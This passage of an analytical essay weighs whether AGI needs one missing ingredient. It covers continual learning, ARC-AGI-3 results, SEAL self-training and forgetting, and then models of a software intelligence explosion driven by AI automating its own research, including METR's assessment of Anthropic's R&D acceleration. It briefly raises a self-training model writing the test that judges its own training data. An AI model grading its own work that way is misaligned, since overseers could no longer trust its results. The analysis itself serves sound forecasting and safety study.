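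Sutskever's complaint is about how much experience a learner needs, not whether it keeps learning after release. A system could update its weights every night and still be a poor employee because it needs thousands of examples where a person needs three. So even on the account of continual learning's advocates, at least two pieces may be missing.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more trying to build small AI tools for producing the Dwarkesh Podcast, and found it hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them. A human assistant who starts out mediocre improves by noticing her mistakes and learning what her employer likes, but a model stays about as good as it was on the first day. Patel compared the usual remedy, a longer prompt, to teaching the saxophone by sending each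 pupil away after one mistake and giving the next one improved written instructions.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he used this to challenge people who expected AGI soon. Companies were paying for practice environments that taught AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. His argument leaves out the possibility that the training itself produces better learners, as practice on many tasks does in meta-learning.

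Patel thought continual learning was missing and hard to get, but he expected systems to acquire it by degrees rather than through a single breakthrough. The Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes him as expecting some laboratory to get "initial traction" on the problem and release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning. Human-level continual learning might then take another 5 to 10 years. He pointed out that GPT-3 had not solved in-context learning either, and that people were still improving it five years later. He therefore doubted that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead of the rest.

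He has since changed his mind about the timing. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is some evidence against the view that AI has to learn on the job like an employee before it can do original work. But proofs are unusual work, because the problem fits on a page and a computer can check the answer.

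### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave the most exact account of what a good learner is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks were from anything it had met. If we leave out the averaging over tasks, his formula for one task is roughly

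intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are whatever the system knows before it starts. Suppose two systems with the same priors reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. A program that has memorised every position would score close to zero, because it needed a huge amount of experience and had nothing left to generalise. Chollet defined the terms using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so he had to approximate them with tests.

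Since the formula is a ratio, a system can have any amount of intelligence, which fits the gradual view. The formula also doesn't measure whether the learning lasts, so a system could score highly and forget everything it learned by the next day.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to hold priors constant by using only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games.

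In January 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, still thought models fell short. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), frontier models' reasoning depended on how well their training had covered the knowledge a task required. Results on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support this at first. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

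By September, a model had overtaken the typical person on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. So a model with frozen weights can now learn a new game from less play than most people need. If you count experience in actions, Sutskever's remark about generalisation no longer holds in this domain.

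It is less clear how Astra would do on Chollet's full measure. It reasoned at length between moves, and the test cost almost $19,000 to run. Its priors also include training on more text than any person could read. ARC Prize tries to make that irrelevant by designing games that need only basic ideas, but general practice at solving puzzles could still help.

### What a frozen model can remember

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much performance depends on memory outside the weights. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. The table combines ARC Prize's scores with those that Faisal reports.

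| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Each model has the same weights in both columns, so better memory alone raised scores by 16 to 48 points. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory, but did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could retain its reasoning and condense its history, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness.

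The gradualist reply to Byrnes and Patel begins with the ways deployed models can already learn. A long context lets a model learn within a conversation, as GPT-3 did in a small way. Written notes and files let it carry lessons from one conversation to the next. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the ARC Prize's award for papers, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. This is lasting learning of a sort, because the record remains after the conversation ends.

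Companies also retrain their models. The ARC Prize results list new OpenAI models on July 9, September 2, September 29 and November 17, or one every four to eight weeks. If a company trains each new model on what happened to the last one, it has a slow form of continual learning. One advantage over human learning is that every copy of the model gets what one copy learned.

None of these fully replaces what Patel's assistant does. Notes help with facts and rules, but less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of which minute of an interview will hold an audience. A condensed history loses detail. A game also takes far fewer steps than six months at a job, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model's notes would still be useful after that long.

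The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores might suggest a missing ingredient. OpenAI's best score went from 7.78 percent in July to 62.7 percent in September, even with the less helpful harness. Other models have scored in between, however, such as Claude Opus 5 at 30 percent. Stronger evidence comes from comparing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model. Both scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and they were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4 percent and Inkling 2 Small 2.6 percent.

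The older tests missed some difference between the two models. It may be an ability to learn by exploring, which Sonnet has and Inkling lacks. It may also be the fifty-step effect, since finishing a game takes a long series of good moves. The harness may account for part of the gap. Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest a difference of degree. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 54.8, 59.3 and 62.7 percent at higher settings, while the cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because it needed fewer moves.

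### A model that writes its own lessons

If notes can't capture everything, a system can change its weights instead. *Test-time training* does this for a single problem. The system makes extra practice examples out of the problem, briefly trains on them, answers, and normally discards the change. This has worked well on ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* reports competitive results from networks with 7 million parameters and no prior training. In 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. These small networks need little compute and are probably the closest thing so far to what Byrnes predicted, although they solve only one kind of puzzle.

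In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system whose changes are meant to last. The model writes its own training material, called a *self-edit*, much as our student of Spanish might make her own flashcards from a textbook. SEAL has to learn to write good self-edits.

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of implications. If the passage says that a bridge replaced the town's ferry in 1932, the model might write that people crossed by boat in 1931. It does this five times, giving five different self-edits.
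2. For each self-edit, the system makes a copy of the model and trains the copy on that text by ordinary gradient descent.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.
4. The system keeps the self-edit whose copy answered best. It repeats the process for 50 passages.
5. The original model trains on the 50 winning self-edits, so that it will write more like them next time. Then the next round begins.

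Steps 1 and 2 are the inner loop, and the rest is the outer loop, which improves how the model prepares its lessons. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues asked the model 974 questions about 200 passages it had not seen before, and measured the percentage it answered correctly from memory.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
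| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Just reading the passage taught the model almost nothing it could recall later. Writing notes helped, and learning to write better notes helped more. A model with 7 billion parameters taught itself about as well as the much larger GPT-4.1 could teach it. But learning to write better notes added 7.3 points for one passage and only 2.8 points for 200. Each further round of learning also helped less, so this self-improvement loop flattened out quickly too.

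In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles. It picked the step size, the number of passes through the data, and which rotated or resized versions of the examples to practise on. After the outer loop, 29 of its 40 attempts at eight new puzzles succeeded, compared with 8 before the outer loop and none without any training. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best hand-made settings, so the result shows that it learned to choose good settings but doesn't show that it became good at ARC.

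SEAL also needs a lot of compute and outside supervision. One round takes 750 separate training runs, or about six hours on two high-end chips. Every passage must come with questions and answers, which most experience at work lacks. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but then it would be writing the test used to judge its own training material.

SEAL also does not change the rule that turns training material into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or rewrites the surrounding software. But in both projects, the model supplies only the data and some settings, and a fixed procedure updates the weights.

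### Forgetting

Zweiger and colleagues then gave SEAL a stream of passages, updating the model after each one and retesting it on the earlier ones. Its performance on those earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, known in neural networks since the 1980s, and it is the main reason companies don't train deployed models continuously.

You can see why new learning can damage old learning in a model with two weights. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which correctly give 2 for the input (1, 1). Now you train it to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero, gradient descent changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The new answer is right, but the input (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

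The network went wrong because it was trained only on the new fact, although the weights 3 and −1 fit both. Training it on the two examples together finds weights that fit both, which is why companies retrain on a mix of old and new data. You can also restrict the update to changes that leave the old answer alone. Here that means raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount, and a change of 2 gives 3 and −1. Zweiger and colleagues mention this type of restriction as a possible remedy for SEAL. However, each protected fact leaves less freedom to learn. In this tiny model two such facts would fix both weights, and a larger network can protect more facts before it runs out of freedom too.

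Engineers already use continual-learning methods on narrower problems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration brought new sensor data while the old products stayed in production, and the factory could not store everything and retrain from scratch. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, which included training further on the new data. The result shows that engineers can reduce forgetting, but it comes from prediction models with a single task, so we can't infer from it how well a language model would retain a year of varied office work.

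The gradual view also has a threshold, because a system must learn more than it forgets in order to improve. If each week of work teaches a system 100 useful things and erases 120, it gets worse every week, and its owner will keep the weights frozen. If better methods cut the loss to 80, it improves every week, and its owner has a reason to leave learning on.

### What would settle the question

A company could test whether continual learning is one missing piece by giving two copies of the same model the same job for six months. One copy would use a new continual learning method. The other would start each morning from the released weights, with access to its notes and files. The company would repeat this for bookkeeping, laboratory work, video editing and other jobs that have little in common.

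The single-step view predicts that the copy with the new method would pull far ahead in all of them at about the same time, and that it would lose its advantage if the company removed the method. The evidence would be even stronger if the same method worked on a small network trained from scratch, as Byrnes expects, and that network learned unrelated jobs without anyone preparing data or practice environments for them. One such result, with a thousandth of the computing of a 2022 language model, would be very hard to reconcile with the gradual view.

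The gradual view predicts a smaller gap that closes at different times in different jobs. Better notes might be enough for bookkeeping, while video editing might need changes to the weights and laboratory work might need both. If systems with frozen weights could do all these jobs as well as people, lasting changes to the weights would not have been necessary. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence for this in short games, where notes and retained reasoning made up most of the difference.

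Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test a different ability, invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. If models learn to invent while still forgetting each day's work, then a lack of continual learning was not what held invention back. Companies might also adopt continual learning suddenly, once systems retain more than they lose, so a wave of new products would not by itself show that a missing piece had arrived. To tell whether one had, researchers would need to have measured how much successive systems retained from each week of work before anyone thought them good enough to sell.

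## Returns to research: how a gradual process can have a threshold

In the 1950 paper that proposed educating a child machine, Turing asked whether minds have a critical size, as atomic piles (early nuclear reactors) do. He compared an idea that reaches a mind from outside to a neutron entering a pile. In a small pile, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical size, because an idea put to them produced on average less than one new idea. In a few minds, a single idea could lead to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine of that kind could be built.

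The piece of uranium that takes a pile past its critical size is no different from the pieces already there. If machines are like piles, both views are partly right, because ability rises gradually but at some point the consequences change in kind. Yudkowsky used the chain reaction to make a similar point in 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking you get back when you use thinking to build a better thinker. He urged people on all sides to write down the return curves they had in mind, and several economists and AI researchers have since done so.

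### The model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with it. If A doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, either because they run twice as many AI researchers or because each one is twice as productive. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The model assumes that

A = I^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when I doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, people have to quadruple the total effort to double A.

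Suppose AI does all the research and nobody adds any computers. Effort then accumulates at a rate proportional to A, so dI/dt = cA for some constant c. The time each doubling takes can be derived in four steps.

1. To double A, the total effort I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling starts from a total that is larger by that factor, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort.
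3. But A is now twice as high, so the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes, relative to the last | 0.71 times as long | the same time | twice as long |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
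| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 96 months |
| Time for five doublings | 17 months | 30 months | 15.5 years |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that any number of doublings would fit into 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. No real system would keep doubling like this, because r has to fall as software nears the physical limits of its hardware. The model predicts only that progress speeds up for as long as r stays above 1.

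The threshold is exactly 1, but you would hardly notice a system crossing it. The second doubling takes 5.8 months if r is 1.05 and 6.2 months if r is 0.95. By the eleventh doubling, the times are 4.3 and 8.6 months. The two kinds of growth are very different in the long run, since one keeps speeding up and the other keeps slowing down, but it would take years of measurements to tell them apart.

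A loop below the threshold can also be fast at first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider a case where full automation cuts the time for the first doubling to one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, so progress slows from the start, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good within a year.

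In this model, r depends mostly on the subject being researched, because it reflects how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Two laboratories could run equally capable AI researchers and get runaway progress in one field and a slowdown in the other. This is a problem for a Kwisatz Haderach argument, which attributes the difference to the machine itself.

### Estimates of r

People can estimate r before AI does any of the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If a field's software doubled in efficiency three times while total research on it doubled twice, r was 1.5. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r this way for several kinds of software and re-estimates it for the whole American economy. Forethought reports the paper's central figures for the fields where Epoch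 AI's summary gives only a chart.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.25 (an earlier study found 0.32) |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

The chess figure rests on the best data. Stockfish is open-source, and its developers measure how much stronger each change makes it. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them, and used the number of tests the developers ran to measure effort. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be on either side of 1. For the last four fields in the table, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of people who had published in each field. That is in effect one data point per field, and the plausible range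 for image recognition ran from 0.8 to 2.4.

Newer estimates are somewhat higher but no more certain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Two of the three 90 percent intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Assuming the central estimates are correct, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

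That calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume it would less than double the rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the rate of progress, with the same average r of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. The change is modest compared with the uncertainty about r.

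The estimates could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that AI researchers' computing power was growing quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to ideas may have come from hardware. This would make r lower once hardware stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and fine-tuning, which would make r higher. The model also treats researchers as interchangeable, although many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Forethought put r at between 1 and 4 after allowing for the missing improvements, then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, a range with the threshold well inside it.

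### Work that stays at human speed

The model so far assumes that AI does all the work. Suppose instead that a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of the work instantly but people must still do the other 10. The project now takes 10 days, and no further improvement in AI will shorten it. If 10 percent of the work stays at human speed, progress can be at most ten times as fast.

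The limit rises as the human share shrinks. At 50 percent it is 2, at 10 percent it is 10, at 1 percent it is 100, and at zero it disappears. Automation could therefore proceed at a steady pace while nearly all its effect came at the end. An observer might credit the sudden jump to the last ability the machine gained, even if that ability was no more remarkable than the others.

Nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate, or how much they would hold back the others. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automation can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if it spreads through both software and hardware research quickly enough. Explosive growth is therefore possible in principle while humans still do some of the research, but the result doesn't establish how fast their share will fall.

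AI may also speed up only part of what it is trying to improve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as cheap would roughly halve the total cost, and further improvements to it would save almost nothing. Progress would look explosive while that process was getting cheaper, and then it would stall.

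Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They multiplied three quantities.

- **Returns to research.** They took this to be about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent on improving them have both been roughly tripling every year.
- **Gain in capability.** They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
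- **Gain in research productivity per point.** This is the least certain quantity. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they put it at around 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency doubles the productivity of research, which works out to about 15 percent per point. At 9 percent, a doubling of efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, and the product of the three quantities is about 0.6, below the threshold of 1. They call the calculation very rough, and engineers' reports of their own speed-up are weak evidence. But they also see signs that the 9 percent has been rising, so on their account AI is approaching the threshold even though no one has discovered a new ingredient.

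### Computers for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often combine two inputs in a formula with a parameter, ρ, that measures how easily one can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits output. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) gives an example with ρ at −0.2, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If the two inputs have equal weight, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when it is −0.5 and 1,024 when it is −0.1. Small differences in ρ can therefore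 change the limit greatly, and researchers do not have a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

Counting computing power as a research input also lowers the estimates of r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the case where computing power makes up about two thirds of the input to research. Doubling the labour alone then raises the total input by a third of a doubling, so the returns to labour are about a third of the original estimate. The central estimates fall from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.63, and the predicted explosion becomes a slowdown.

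Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers could get round the shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With plenty of labour, every experiment could have a better design, fewer bugs and a more thorough analysis, and a laboratory could concentrate on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools.

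The argument about cheaper experiments is weaker if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the latest training run. If companies then use the gains in efficiency for larger effective training runs, the experiments have to grow as well. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a runaway based on software alone would be impossible in that case, though nobody knows whether experiments have to keep pace. Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, offers some evidence that they do. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check.

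A company could settle much of this by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour as a cheaper option or, cheaper still, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

Companies will also keep buying computers, so the assumption of fixed hardware is conservative. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power available for running AI grows by about 2.5 times a year. If the model includes this growth, software improves exponentially even when r is below 1, and its growth rate settles at g × r / (1 − r), where g is the growth rate of computing power. When r is 0.5 this equals g, so software also improves by about 2.5 times a year. When r is 0.8 the rate is four times g, and when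 r is 0.9 it is nine times g. The growth rate rises smoothly with r, and ever more steeply as r approaches 1.

### The time each round takes

The 20-month limit in the r = 2 example requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in finite time. Toby Ord of Oxford University argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this comes from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI researchers have to finish building a system before it can help with the next one.

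Suppose that A starts at 1 and that each round adds A² to it. If every round takes three months, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in a year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. If the same gain accrued continuously, A would become infinite after three months. Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time is possible only if the length of the rounds approaches zero quickly enough.

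In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where progress would speed up without limit. If computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But factories take time to retool, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

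Forethought argues that training can get shorter too. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to train a model that is effectively ten times as large and the rest to finish in a third of the time. Repeating this would shorten each round. There is probably a minimum length, however, and once a laboratory reaches it, growth can no longer accelerate toward infinity, which nobody expected it to do. Growth could still be very fast, and the loop would still have a threshold.

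### Chollet and the progress of science

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that many self-improving systems already exist. Better factory robots build better factory robots, empires use their armies to gain the means for larger armies, and investors reinvest their profits, but none of these systems has grown explosively. He thought science was the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, since its discoveries give scientists better tools for making discoveries. Yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He concluded that far more scientists and better instruments had only kept progress steady.

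His explanation was that when one part of a system improves, the others become bottlenecks. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training, specialise more narrowly and have more trouble coordinating. On this view, a brilliant AI would be one more part of a civilisation that has been improving itself for thousands of years, and its arrival would not change the pace of improvement much.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that world output has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. He also thought Chollet's definition of self-improvement was too broad to be useful. It covered any process in which results feed back into causes, including both neutrons multiplying in a bomb and interest building up in a savings account, which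 grow at very different speeds. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been steady, but he blamed human institutions and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning, which a machine could avoid by copying what it knew.

Chollet's example of steady scientific progress and Yudkowsky's example of economic growth don't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. In both cases, the number of researchers grew exponentially, mostly for outside reasons such as larger populations and more universities. Exponentially growing effort gives steady exponential progress for any value of r. If r is 0.3 and effort grows by 5 percent a year, technology improves by 1.5 percent a year, which is roughly the rate seen in rich countries.

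The estimates for the American economy do support Chollet on one point. If AI took over all of its research and r stayed between 0.25 and 0.32, each doubling of technology would take four to eight times as long as the one before, and there would be no runaway. But the estimates for software are several times higher, so the steady progress of science as a whole is poor evidence about AI research. The feedback loop is also faster in AI research. A discovery in physics might lead to more physicists a generation later, by making the economy richer, whereas an improvement in AI software can lead to more AI researchers as soon as the developer installs it.

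Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed less about bottlenecks than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers 1,000 times without giving them faster computers, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50 times. He was conceding a severe bottleneck, though his guess is still more optimistic than the roughly 10 times that the formula gives with ρ at −0.2. Chollet would need to show that the speedup factor is close to 1.

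### Thorstad and the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the growth assumptions more systematically. He argues that an intelligence explosion would require the intelligence of AI systems to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, a pattern so unusual that people who predict it need very good evidence. He thinks they have not provided it. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, for instance, assumes the returns it would need to establish.

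Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow down. Good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought only linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

The chip figures are compatible with an intelligence explosion. Over four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore brought about five doublings of transistors, even though ideas about chips got much harder to find. That makes r about 5, close to the values of 5 to 7 that Forethought cites for computing hardware. Chips could not do the research that improved them, so progress did not explode.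 The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The question is whether they get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

Linear gains in performance are a better objection, because the model assumes that better software means proportionately more research. The Epoch Capabilities Index follows the pattern Thorstad describes, with each doubling of efficiency adding the same 4.5 points. But linear gains in a score can still bring exponential gains in research if each point raises productivity by the same percentage. Much therefore depends on whether that percentage is nearer 9 or 15, which a measurement of intelligence alone could not settle.

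Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is hardest to meet on how long the acceleration would last. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software has to become about 360 times as good before progress is ten times as fast as today, and r has to stay above 1 throughout. The historical estimates of r cannot show that it would, because they come from years when effort and hardware were both growing and no AI was doing the research. The economic models behind these estimates also have a good record only for growth of a few percent a year.

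Forethought answers that there is probably a lot of room for improvement, because the first systems able to automate AI research will most likely have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up. Better software should be able to get much closer to the brain's efficiency. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and a co-author give about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That would be dramatic, but far from infinite growth, and even the 60 percent depends on r staying high after AI has replaced the people whose work produced the estimates of r.

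## What AI companies' own research shows

The growth model depends on how much AI companies' models already speed up the work of making better ones, which only the companies can measure. In 2026 they published more of their records and let outside evaluators examine some of the rest.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough study so far came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff had access to much of Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published a week later, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wrote that it would not be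 surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is how quickly AI models' benchmark scores have risen. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam-setting that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

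A line like this can get steeper without any feedback loop. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose the score used to rise by 10 points a year, then rose by 19 in one year. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. Ord's estimate for the real data is also about 1.4 times.

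Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but checking it against public data convinced him. METR itself tried different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version still showed progress becoming about twice as fast.

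The rest of the evidence is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

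### How much of the speed-up is AI's doing

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the pace has doubled, AI adds about 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times that rate. If Ord is right and the same share applies, AI adds only about 0.3 times the old rate.

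AI seems to have contributed much less when progress first sped up. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced Mythos, it said that it had interviewed the people involved and could attribute the gains it had identified to human research (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*). So people probably started the acceleration, and AI's help came to matter more over the following year.

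Epoch AI found another possible cause of acceleration across the industry. On three of its four measures of capability, *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before answering, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth measure did not accelerate. Companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI could not separate the causes.

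METR's figure does not establish that the loop is getting stronger. If Claude made research twice as fast and its contribution then stopped growing, the line would get steeper once and then stay straight, whereas a strengthening loop would keep making it steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, but one year of data is too little to tell whether the line got steeper once or is still getting steeper.

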